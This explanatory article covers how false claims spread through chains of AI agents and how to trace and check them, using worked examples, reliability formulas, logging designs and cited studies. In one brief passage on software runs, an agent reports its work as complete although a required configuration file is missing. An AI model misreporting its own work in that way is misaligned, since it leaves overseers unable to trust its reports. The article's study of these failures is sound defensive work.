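# Tracing AI errors to their origin and checking outputs between pipeline stages

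## How a wrong fact travels through a chain of AI steps

In an AI pipeline, the output of one AI step becomes the input of the next. A bank might use one to turn a company's annual filing into a two-page briefing. The first step pulls figures out of the filing, the second calculates with them, and the third writes the text. Each step is usually a call to a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) with instructions for one job. Developers often call a model with such a role an agent, especially when it can use tools such as web search. A stage is one step, or a group of steps doing the same job, so ten calls that each summarize one chapter of a book form a single stage. A handoff is the passing of text, data or instructions from one stage to the next.

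A claim is a single self-contained statement that someone can check as true or false. "Costs rose 8 percent because of supply problems" contains two claims, one about a number and one about a cause, and the first can be true while the second is false. The origin of an error is the earliest step or source that introduced it, though "introduced" needs a more precise definition for two people to reliably name the same step. A carrier is a later step that repeats, rewords or builds on an error it received. These errors are hard to find mostly because a carrier can work correctly and still pass the error on.

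### The $71.2 billion figure

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) introduces an experiment with planted errors through an example in which four AI steps produce a short analysis of the aircraft maker Boeing. The researcher step reads the company's filing and reports the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, but the figure in the filing is $63.1 billion. The analyst step receives the researcher's text without the filing and computes that costs rose 8.3 percent over the year. The writer step then says that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer step also lacks the filing, so it can check only whether the text is internally consistent. It is, and the reviewer step approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

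The error changes form at each handoff, and each form is harder to check than the last. In the researcher's text it is a number, which anyone with the filing can check against the right line in a minute. In the analyst's text it is also a ratio, so checking it means redoing the division with figures for two years. In the writer's text it is a causal claim, "headwinds", which no line of the filing plainly contradicts. The number doesn't look odd either. It is about 12.8 percent too high, which Singh and Pawar consider well within the plausible range for a company of this size.

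They give no figure for the previous year, so nobody can recompute the 8.3 percent from a source. The two numbers do imply one, however. If costs rose 8.3 percent to $71.2 billion, they started at about $65.7 billion, and against that base the true $63.1 billion is a fall of about 4 percent. On the example's own arithmetic, then, the writer step explained a rise that never happened. (This is a point about the illustration. It says nothing about Boeing's actual accounts.)

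Suppose a reader notices something wrong in the approved report. Only the first step made a mistake, and it is the step furthest from the report. The reader would more naturally suspect the writer step, which produced the sentence, or the reviewer step, which let it through. But the writer and the analyst followed their instructions, and stricter instructions for the reviewer would not help, because the text is consistent and the reviewer has nothing else to compare it with.

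Errors commonly seem to enter a run long before they become visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from start to finish and mark where each error entered. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median error entered 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap between entry and visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. The early entry is the more informative result, because they define the symptom as the final failing output or the end of the run, which makes the gap long by definition. The entry points rest on a model's annotations without a human check of agreement, although the marked step fell within one step of an independent human label in 59 percent of those 88 runs.

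Correcting only the last step leaves the error's effects elsewhere. An editor who replaces $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion in the final text still leaves the 8.3 percent, the headwinds and the supply chain. Even if the editor fixes all of these, $71.2 billion remains in the researcher's stored output, and the next report that draws on it will start from the same wrong number. Automatic repairs fail in much the same way. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the system responded to trouble 34 times, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong information, and four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the wrong information behind it. The sample included only failed runs, which excluded any run that repaired itself and succeeded, so the result doesn't show how often repair works in general.

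A controlled experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to repair the right agent. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled the instructions of selected agents in six question-answering workflows, then allowed one repair per run. The damage lowered accuracy from 0.32 to 0.17. Repairing the agent whose work had declined by more than its inputs could explain raised accuracy to 0.31. Always repairing the final agent, or repairing one chosen at random, gave lower accuracy. However, disabled instructions are only loosely comparable to a false figure.

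### Why four agreeing steps can be one piece of evidence

When the Boeing run ends, all four steps give $71.2 billion. The last three got the figure from the first, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

Suppose the researcher step misreads one figure in twenty. If the other three steps copy its figure, the chance that all four are wrong is still one in twenty. If all four instead read the filing separately, each with the same error rate, and their misreadings were unrelated, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.05^4, or about six in a million. The chance that they all reported the same wrong number would be even smaller. Agreement between steps is therefore stronger evidence when more of them have read the source independently, and here only one has.

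Yu and colleagues measured something close to this difference by inserting factual errors into questions that require combining several documents. They gave the false information either to every agent that read the shared input or to only one agent. Averaged over the six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the agents shared the error. It fell by roughly 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it, because the others still had clean text. The largest of the three models was the most accurate on clean inputs, but it still lost between 21 and 33 points in each workflow when the error was shared.

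Separate access to the source doesn't guarantee independent checks either, because copies of one model may misread the same table in the same way. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by letting the chance of a wrong acceptance depend on the answer under review, instead of fixing it for each checker. Suppose a check accepts 20 percent of wrong answers. If every wrong answer has the same 20 percent chance of passing each time, three checks in a row let through 0.8 percent of them. But if one wrong answer in five always passes and the others never do, three checks let through 20 percent, the same as one check.

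### The formula for a chain of steps, and what it assumes

In the simplest model of a pipeline's reliability, if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. At 95 percent per step, ten steps all succeed about 60 percent of the time, and twenty steps about 36 percent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an upper bound of e^(−εn) on the probability of success, where ε is the error rate per step. When εn reaches 1, the chance of success is at most about 37 percent.

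Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same formula for chain length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The number of steps at which success falls to a level s is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy of each step. At 95 percent step accuracy, a chain is more likely than not to succeed for up to 13 steps. At 99 percent, the limit is 68 steps, about five times as many.

All of this assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that no later step repairs an error, and that every error ruins the result. Real pipelines violate each of these assumptions, and the violations don't all change the final error rate in the same direction.

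Independence fails when earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did at turn 100, and using larger models did not eliminate the effect. For such models, p^n is too high. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect even when the entire history was wrong. However, the experiment counted only new mistakes, because it scored each turn on whether the model correctly updated whatever total it already had. A model that made no new mistakes would still carry an inherited error, such as the $71.2 billion figure, to the end.

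Later agents in a chain sometimes repair earlier errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran chains of two and three agents on general-knowledge topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Later agents corrected or weakened the false content in 54.6 percent of these transitions and made it worse in 7.3 percent. In another 15.2 percent they deleted the claim or overcorrected it, which may be why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-agent chains even as unsupported content declined. The figures come from automated scoring, and a "weakened" claim may only be a vaguer one, but they are still evidence that errors don't always grow.

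The setting probably explains much of the contrast with the Boeing case. Each agent in those chains received the original question and everything earlier agents had written, and the model's training had covered the topics to some extent. The analyst step in the Boeing pipeline received only the previous step's text, and the fact in question was one line of one filing.

Not every error is fatal. A report's conclusion can still hold when a date in a footnote is wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar argument about tokens, the word fragments that models produce one at a time. It argues that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens carry the long-range dependencies, so most token errors need not ruin the whole output. However, the paper describes its framework as a synthesis with no fitted curves, and applying its argument to pipeline steps requires a further inference.

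In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute a cryptographic checksum through 196 dependent tool calls. The test came close to satisfying the assumption that every error is fatal, since one wrong digit spoils the answer. With p at 0.99, the formula gives a success rate of about 14 percent. On the main provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were right, or 62 percent. This doesn't refute the formula, because a step accuracy of 99.75 percent would yield the same 62 percent, and nobody had measured p separately. Another 71 sessions on that provider never produced an answer. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20 percent, although some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. The formula is best used as a baseline, and its result is very sensitive to p, since a quarter of a percentage point per step can decide whether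 a long chain is usable.

### Checking at handoffs and tracing after the fact

One way to act on an error of this kind is to check at handoffs, which means examining a stage's output before the next stage receives it. A check that blocks rejected work is called a gate. In the Boeing pipeline, a gate that compared the researcher's figures with the filing would have stopped the $71.2 billion figure before the analyst step ran, so no growth rate or headwinds based on it would have needed correcting.

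A gate must compare a stage's output with something that stage did not produce. It also needs a rule for what happens after a rejection. A gate adds time or expense to every run, including those without errors. It keeps errors from spreading, but only those it can detect.

Checking every step can make a chain much less likely to fail, even when the check is mediocre. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that if a check follows each of a chain's n steps, the chance that the chain fails is at most n times q, where q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. For example, a chain might have twenty steps that each err 5 percent of the time, and a check that accepts every correct output and one in five wrong ones, with a new attempt after each rejection. About 1 percent of accepted outputs are then wrong, so the chain fails at most 21 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent without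 checks. The calculation assumes that each new attempt is independent, so a step that misreads the same table the same way each time will do worse.

The evidence needed for such checks is often already in the run. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven.

Tracing starts with a suspect claim in a finished output and works backwards. It requires the text that each step produced and a record of which texts were used to make it. Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a research method for tracing, represents a run as a graph in which each source passage and each output is a point, and arrows lead from each text to the texts that a model made from it. Following the arrows backwards from a claim reveals its provenance (its path from the source) if the source supports it, or the stage where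 the error probably entered if the source doesn't.

After someone notices an error in a report, tracing can show which step to fix and which other outputs used the same wrong figure. In the Boeing case, a person would trace the figure back from the approved text through the writer's draft, the analyst's calculation and the researcher's notes, and find $71.2 billion in all of them but $63.1 billion in the filing. If the pipeline had kept only the final report and the filing, they could tell that the figure was wrong but not which of the four steps introduced the error.

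## Keeping records that make a trace possible

A run record is the stored log of a run, including the inputs and outputs of each step. It is hard to rebuild afterwards because a model may answer the same request differently the second time, and web pages and databases change. The pipeline therefore has to record every run as it happens, including runs that nobody will need to trace.

### What to store for each step

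The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logs of a whole run from logs of each invocation (a model call or tool use). Tracing a claim requires invocation logs, with identifiers that link the invocations of one run. Many logs also include timings and token counts, which help with costs but can't show where a figure came from.

A minimal record for the first two steps of the Boeing run might look like this. The figures are from Singh and Pawar's example, and the rest is illustrative.

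| Field | Researcher step | Analyst step |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 1, step 1 | Run 1, step 2 |
| Instructions | P1, version 3: report the main cost figures | P2, version 1: calculate changes over the year |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Name, version and settings |
| Tool call and result | Extract the cost table from D1; result saved as T1 | None |
| Texts received | T1 | T2 |
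| Output, in full | T2: cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion | T3: costs rose 8.3 percent |
| Source version | D1: annual filing, retrieval date, file fingerprint | None |

Every text has its own identifier, so a person can trace an error from T3 back through T2 and T1 to the filing. VeriTrail builds its graph from links of this kind. The tool result, T1, shows whether the model made the mistake. If T1 already contains $71.2 billion, the extraction tool misread the filing, and a better model would not have helped. If T1 contains $63.1 billion, the model miscopied it.

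The published example leaves out the previous year's figure, but the analyst's input shows where that figure came from. If T2 contains it, the researcher step supplied it. If not, the analyst step took it from the model's training or made it up, and correcting the $71.2 billion would not fix this second error.

The instructions show whether a step failed to follow a good instruction or followed a bad one. The file fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, shows whether the filing someone opens today is the one the step read. Text that a system saves to memory for later runs needs the same fields.

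The program that runs the pipeline should write all these records, because a model's own account of what it used may be wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in a record by whether the program logged them, a person or model inferred them later, or the agent declared them. Declared links, such as citations that a model writes, are the weakest.

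A program can log that T2 entered the analyst's call, but finding out whether T2 changed the answer requires rerunning the step without it, and finding out whether T2 supports the answer requires reading both. For systems that auditors will examine, *From Agent Traces to Trust* therefore recommends logging each step and using the rest of the budget for the ability to rerun steps and a fixed procedure for judging support, neither of which logging every token would provide.

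### What a complete record adds

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the missing fields matter. They placed a small program between three agent systems and their models to record every request and response without changing the agents. Of 380 runs, 220 failed, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failed run. A language model that could look through the record then tried to identify both.

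| Record available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task, agent setup and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without each step's inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The 76 percent improvement that the researchers report is relative, a rise from 17 to 30 percent. Inputs account for more of it than the setup does. Who&When, an older collection of 184 failures, stores only outputs, and the same researchers judged that developers could not reliably locate the cause in at least 21 percent of its cases.

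Even with a complete record, the model was wrong about the step where the error began 70 percent of the time. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy only from 30 to 33 percent. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, since the experts' first independent labels for the step agreed only moderately (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

A thin record or a weak method can cause poor results like these, and the score alone doesn't show which one did. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 auditing methods on the evidence available before, during and after a run.

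Before a run, an auditor has only the configuration, so the test was to find tools or permissions that an agent's task doesn't require. A language model scored 0.695 on F1, a measure that rewards finding excess permissions without raising false alarms, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission. In one of the six sources, the needed tool always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged everything after it scored a perfect 1. No method can catch a wrong figure before the run, because no step has produced any figures yet.

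The methods were used to predict failure during a run from the part completed so far. On coding tasks, a method that used the dependencies between steps scored 0.742 a quarter of the way through, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Failed runs in this collection were shorter, so a flexible model that used only run size reached 0.794, in a slightly different calculation. Neither method provides a usable alarm, because nobody knows when a live run is a quarter finished. On a second collection of runs, in which agents served users under set policies, no method reached 0.70 at any point.

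After a run, the auditor can ask which step went wrong. On 126 failed runs from Who&When, GPT-5.5 identified the right step 45 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the best method without a language model and 12 percent for a random choice. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50 percent. Chen and colleagues report that earlier tests on Who&When reached about 13 percent. The tests used different subsets and procedures, but a stronger model may help at least as much as a fuller record. Neither study measures the two effects together.

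These collections contain failed tasks, which are only loosely comparable to false statements in a report. Zhao and colleagues also planted faults closer to the Boeing error, for example by cutting a step off from the information it depended on. They did not count those results as evidence, because in one version a simple rule could spot every edit, and nobody had yet confirmed by hand that the planted faults were real.

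### A log beside the run

A pipeline can keep provenance in a separate log, in labels inside each message, or in the wording of the generated text. A log can hold everything in the table above and requires nothing from the models. It is the natural default for a pipeline that one organization controls.

A log fails as a tracing tool when the text leaves the organization that keeps the log. A paragraph pasted into an email has no link back to the log, and an outside partner may refuse to share its own log. The system's operator can also edit or truncate the log. This hardly matters to a team debugging its own pipeline, but an outside auditor has to trust the operator. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no protection against tampering in the published descriptions of the systems it compared.

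Signatures solve only part of this problem. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order. A signature proves who sent the request, but the sender's own claims are what is in doubt. The protocol therefore sends the agent's tool calls through a separate signing service that the agent can't control, so the receiver can compare a claim with a record that the sender did not write. In the Boeing run, such a record could prove what the extraction tool returned, but not that the tool had read the filing correctly.

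### Source labels inside each message

Labels pass the next step information that a log would only store. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (November 2026) tested whether labels also change what happens to a claim as it moves down a chain.

The experiment used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia, and included only those that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim passed through five model calls, and each call had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next agent. No call received any new evidence. Five chains each used a different small open model throughout. Another passed the claim through all five models, always in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. Every claim went through each chain three times.

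In the baseline, an agent received only the previous agent's text. In the labelled version, it received a structured record with the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the history of earlier handoffs. It had to return the same fields.

To classify the changes, a separate model estimated whether the output implied the original claim and vice versa. The procedure checked for contradictions first, so that it would not count a rejection of the claim as an expansion of it. Cao and Dou set the thresholds using 145 outputs that a language model had labelled, with a person correcting the labels. The table gives the results after the fifth agent as percentages.

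| Class | Rule | One model, text only | One model, labels | Five models, text only | Five models, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Each implies the other | 62.7 | 97.0 | 31.3 | 95.7 |
| Expanded | Only the output implies the original | 14.7 | 0.5 | 28.9 | 0.7 |
| Contracted | Only the original implies the output | 3.9 | <0.1 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Contradicted | The output conflicts with the original | 11.4 | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.1 |
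| Drifted or lost | Neither implies the other | 7.4 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 |

Labels also coincided with fewer unsupported additions. In the final outputs of the one-model chains, the share of statements with no support in the original claim or the evidence was 31 percent without labels and 2 percent with them. In the mixed chain, it was 59 percent without labels and 3 percent with them. Most of the damage in the unlabelled mixed chain came at the fourth agent, Mistral, where the share of equivalent outputs fell from 79 to 42 percent. The agents always ran in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position.

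The researchers also checked whether the labels survived. An output had complete provenance only if it passed five tests:

- It was valid structured data with a non-empty claim.
- The support status matched the one received.
- The source matched.
- The evidence matched.
- The history and the number of handoffs were right for that stage.

In the one-model chains, between 84 and 94 percent of outputs passed at each stage. In the mixed chain, nearly all passed at four of the stages, but only 65 percent passed at Mistral's. Each test compared an agent's output only with what that agent had received, so the recovery to 99.9 percent at the last stage doesn't mean that 99.9 percent of labels survived the whole chain.

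The labels may not account for all of the large reduction in distorted claims. The labelled agents also had a form with a field for the claim, which is easy to fill by copying. In the mixed chain, every output of the first three agents was equivalent to the original. A third condition, with the same form but no source or status, would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the form. The models were also small, and the task never required an agent to calculate or conclude anything from a claim, which the analyst step does require.

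Labelling a claim does not make it true either. In this experiment, the status was correct from the start because human fact-checkers had assigned it. In the Boeing run, the researcher step would probably have labelled $71.2 billion as supported by the filing, and careful copying would have carried both the wrong figure and its label into the final report. Someone has to check the status where it first appears. After that, the program can copy the source and status fields from message to message itself, so a model like Mistral can't drop them. Derived claims need new labels. The 8.3 percent, for example, depends on two figures and is no better supported than the weaker one.

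### Signals embedded in the generated text

When no log or label survives, the wording of a text can still give some evidence of which agent wrote each part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it can choose next. Readers don't notice the pattern. An auditor who holds all the keys scores the text in overlapping windows of 64 tokens, looks for points where the best-matching key changes, and assigns each stretch between them to an agent.

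With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly. The best statistical method without embedded signals reached 77 percent, and language models that guessed from the text alone reached at most 33 percent. Embedding the signals did not significantly change accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, but each set had only 100 problems, so the tests could have missed a small loss.

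The signal weakens when someone edits the text. Translating the text into French and back had little effect, but translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by nearly six. In these tests, the detector had the true boundaries between agents, so accuracy could fall further in practice. The method also requires every agent to cooperate in advance, and Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery.

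A more basic limit for tracing facts is that the signal identifies only the agent that chose the words. In the Boeing run, the writer step wrote every sentence of the report, so an auditor would correctly attribute the sentence with $71.2 billion to the writer but learn nothing about the researcher. Embedded signals suit documents that join several agents' passages more or less unchanged.

### When a citation supports a claim

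Suppose the researcher's notes cite the filing next to the $71.2 billion figure. The filing exists and is the right document for the topic, but it doesn't support the claim because it contains a different number. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) similarly separates sources that don't exist from sources that exist but don't support the claim.

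*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether links worked, led to relevant pages and supported the specific claims in reports that 14 models wrote from web searches. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but only 39 to 77 percent supported the claim. GPT-5.4 shows the gap most clearly, with 100 percent working links, 94 percent relevant pages and 48 percent supported claims.

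More searching made citations less likely to support their claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92 percent, so a check that only opened the links would have missed the decline.

The exact support rates depend on strict scoring. The judging model counted uncertain cases as failures, and a citation at the end of a passage was treated as applying to every uncited sentence before it, whether or not it was meant to. In an earlier benchmark, citation accuracy for two other systems was between 78 and 94 percent.

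A record should store the cited passage along with the link, with separate fields for whether the source opened, was relevant and supported the claim. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a similar system built for a financial workflow with eight specialized agents. The system splits each answer into single claims, looks for evidence for each, and compares the value, unit and scale of any number. It found support for 87 percent of about 23,000 claims.

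That figure should be treated with caution because the evidence included the agents' own logs. In the Boeing run, a search of the logs would find $71.2 billion in the researcher's notes and could count it as support for the same number in the report. The record should therefore show whether each text came from outside the pipeline, and only outside texts should count as evidence for a fact.

### Storage, privacy and deletion

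Complete records need not be large. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared eight software frameworks for building agents on the same question-answering tasks, using about 600 kilobytes of documents. Six kept enough to rebuild the conversation behind each model call, but their records took up between 0.33 and 5.1 megabytes per task. LangGraph, which used the most space, stored the average byte almost 13 times because it saved the whole history again at every step. When an agent reread one two-kilobyte file 200 times, LangGraph left 323 megabytes in storage.

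Storing each block of text once, under its fingerprint, made the records 5 to 33 times smaller, and every restored file passed the researchers' checks. The same fingerprints can identify texts in the run record. *The Hidden Footprint* estimates that 10,000 tasks a day would produce 51 gigabytes of new data daily with the heaviest default settings, and 3.1 gigabytes with a leaner form that preserves the same history.

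Default settings can also store too little. One framework stored nothing, and another stored data without separating the calls. Of the six that stored the full conversation, only two also stored the agents' standing instructions. A team that relies on defaults may therefore have no record of the instructions an agent was given.

Privacy is harder to manage than volume. Full inputs and outputs can include personal data, confidential documents and passwords. Storing less, restricting access and deleting records after a set time are the usual remedies, but each can leave an auditor without the information they need. *From Agent Traces to Trust* raises the option of sealing only the record's structure, meaning its entries, links and order. An auditor could then detect a missing or reordered entry without seeing private contents.

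Storing each text once makes deletion more complicated. If two runs used the same customer letter, deleting one run removes its reference to the letter but not the letter itself. To delete the letter, the system has to find every reference and then erase the shared copy. Matching fingerprints can also reveal that two customers hold the same document, unless the system computes each customer's fingerprints with a different secret value, which saves less storage.

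Copies outside the store are even harder to erase. Zhao and colleagues removed free-text descriptions from their published agent configurations because some contained contact details, but earlier public versions remain in the project's history. Successful deletion also makes errors harder to trace. If a company erases a source document, the record still links to it, but nobody can compare the suspect figure with the document's contents.

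## Deciding which step counts as the origin

Even with a complete record, two careful people can trace the same error to different steps, because "the first wrong step" has several meanings. It can be the step that introduced the error, the step whose correction would have saved the result, the last chance to catch the error, or the moment when someone could first see it. Researchers have used all four to label failed runs.

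### Four definitions applied to one run

Suppose a pipeline has to order 40 office chairs. The supplier's price list gives $100 per chair and $200 for delivery, so the right total is $4,200.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Chair price | Reports $110 per chair |
| 2. Delivery charge | Reports $20 |
| 3. Total | Has instructions to take both figures from the price list, but copies them from steps 1 and 2 and gets $4,420 |
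| 4. Review | Has the price list and instructions to check every figure, but approves the total unchecked |
| 5. Order | Submits $4,420; the supplier's system rejects the payment and the run ends |

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed agent runs, defines the origin as the earliest recorded step that introduced a decisive error. The error must be relevant to the failure and still unrepaired when the run ends. Steps that only carry out, repeat or reveal an existing error don't count. The origin here is step 1, because the wrong chair price is enough to make the total wrong.

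*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the origin of a wrong answer as the earliest step that, if corrected, makes the final answer right when the later steps are run again. In symbols, it is the smallest t for which y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ^(t)) = y*, where y(τ) is the answer of the original run, y* is the right answer, and τ^(t) is the run with step t corrected.

If the other steps behave as before, correcting step 1 gives $4,020, because the delivery charge is still wrong. Correcting step 2 gives $4,600. Correcting step 3 gives the correct total of $4,200, because a correct version would have taken both figures from the price list. This definition therefore makes step 3 the origin, even though it introduced neither wrong figure. AgentHallu's labellers might still have chosen step 1, since they traced any inherited error back to its source. Their procedure and the formula can pick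 different steps when a run contains two errors.

Chen and colleagues define the origin as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails. An error is still recoverable while a later step is meant to catch it, so the origin moves to the step that misses it, which here is step 4. Nobody can examine every continuation of a real run, and a language model nearly always has some small chance of correcting itself, so in practice annotators have to judge when recovery stopped being realistic.

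The first visible sign is the rejected payment at step 5. It is usually the easiest of the four to find, but it reveals the least about the cause.

These points can be several steps apart in real runs. For *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked three of them in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. Half of the runs had reached their decisive error by step 7, the point of no return by about step 12, and the first visible sign by about step 16. The order can vary, because the first visible sign sometimes appears before the point of no return. "No return" means only that the agent did not recover, since nobody tested whether it could have.

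The LongRCA definition fits best for tracing false claims, with each claim traced separately. The definition assigns one origin to each failed run, but a run can contain several false claims. In the chair order, the wrong price began at step 1 and the wrong delivery charge at step 2, so a team that fixed only step 1 would still order at the wrong total. The other definitions suit other decisions, such as where to check outputs. A working check at step 4 would have stopped both errors.

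An oddity in a run is a candidate for the origin only if it contributed to the failure. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates such errors from anomalies, such as a repeated tool call that did no harm. The origin of an omission is harder to identify. If no step had looked up the delivery charge, no text would contain the error, and an annotator would have to decide which step should have looked it up.

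### Errors at a handoff

When one agent acts on another's instructions, either could be at fault. Zhang and colleagues compare the instruction with what the recipient did. If the instruction already contains the error and the recipient follows it faithfully, the origin is the instructing step. If the recipient departs from a correct instruction or adds a new error, the origin is the recipient's step.

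If the coordinating step's instruction names the wrong year's filing and the Boeing researcher step copies that year's figure exactly, the origin is the instruction. If the instruction names the right filing but the researcher step opens the wrong one, the origin is the researcher step.

The origin is harder to identify when an instruction is incomplete. In one software-repair run, an instruction covered writing code to read a list of installed packages but omitted connecting that code to the function that needed it. The LongRCA annotators placed the origin at the instruction, although it contained nothing false. An omission can therefore count as an error if the task required the missing part. If the task left a detail open and the recipient guessed wrongly, the origin under the rule is the recipient's step.

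The definitions conflict most directly over missed checks. Under the LongRCA rules, the step that introduced an error remains the origin even if a reviewer fails to notice the error. Chen and colleagues move the origin to the reviewer if its job was to catch such errors. In the Boeing run, the reviewer step did not have the filing, so both definitions identify the researcher step as the origin. If the reviewer step had been given the filing and told to check against it, it would be the origin only under Chen and colleagues' definition.

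The name on a log entry may not identify who was responsible either. In another software run, an agent reported that its work was complete, although a required configuration file was missing. The log recorded this report in an entry under the computer terminal's name. The annotators chose that entry as the origin but held the agent responsible.

### A nightly price recorded as a two-night total

One LongRCA run shows how these choices apply to a factual error. A user asked for a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a $1,200 budget. The run took 223 steps and came from TravelPlanner, a set of travel-planning tasks whose rules define lodging prices as nightly.

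The search result at step 72 listed prices without a unit. The lodging agent then wrote five notes in one output, logged as steps 73 to 77, and in each note it recorded a price as the total for two nights. Step 74 listed Lefferts Garden, a one-bedroom property that the agent later recommended, at $317 for two nights, but the actual cost was $634.

Several checks failed to catch the error. A verifier approved the budget, then rechecked the lodging after a change of transport and kept the same two-night reading. Near the end, the managing agent found an arithmetic mistake and lowered the allowance for food and activities from $357 to $257, but it left the lodging at $317. With flights at $596, there seemed to be $287 left for everything else. At the real lodging price, flights and lodging alone came to $1,230.

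The annotators marked step 73, the first of the five notes, as the origin. But step 73 concerns a different property, and the log has no evidence that step 74 depended on it, so someone tracing the $317 figure would stop at step 74. The two answers differ because the logging split one model output into five steps. Step 72 is another candidate because the tool left out the unit, but the price it returned was correct, so it introduced no error under the LongRCA definition. Adding "per night" to the tool's output might still be the best fix.

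This error was not clearly visible during the run. The final itinerary gave no lodging price, and the automatic evaluator reported other failures without running its budget test. Zhang and colleagues found the overspend only by applying the nightly rule afterwards.

### Correcting a step and running again

To check whether a suspected step changed the result, a tester can restore the run to just before that step, substitute a corrected output, rerun the later steps, and check the new result. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses such tests to find minimal repairs that turn failure into success. In *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a set of steps counts as the root cause only if correcting them and rerunning the later steps produces the right answer.

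The test's result depends on which outcome it scores. In the travel run, the lodging price was wrong, but correcting it might not have changed the evaluator's verdict, because the evaluator never checked the budget.

Replaying a run requires the exact earlier state, including files, databases and memory. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used a simulated retailer's back office, where they could replay every recorded action and confirm that each result matched the original byte for byte before they changed anything. Live websites rarely allow this. Matching results don't show that a repair will work, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats whether the replay matches and whether the repair works as separate questions.

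A failed run may succeed on a second attempt by chance, without any correction. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. When Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failed runs from random steps with the original actions, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. So if a run succeeds once after a tester corrects a step, that is only weak evidence that the step caused the failure.

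Their remedy is to run five continuations with the corrected action and five with the original action at the same step. The effect of the correction is the first success rate minus the second. In one of their runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Different models proposed different corrections:

| Step | Correction | Successes, corrected | Successes, original | Effect (points) |
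|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Change a refund amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

The run could be repaired at either step 34 or step 43, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the tester has found the earliest cause. Five repetitions is also a small sample. If the first correction had made no difference, there would still have been about a one in twelve chance that all three successes in the ten runs came from the corrected runs.

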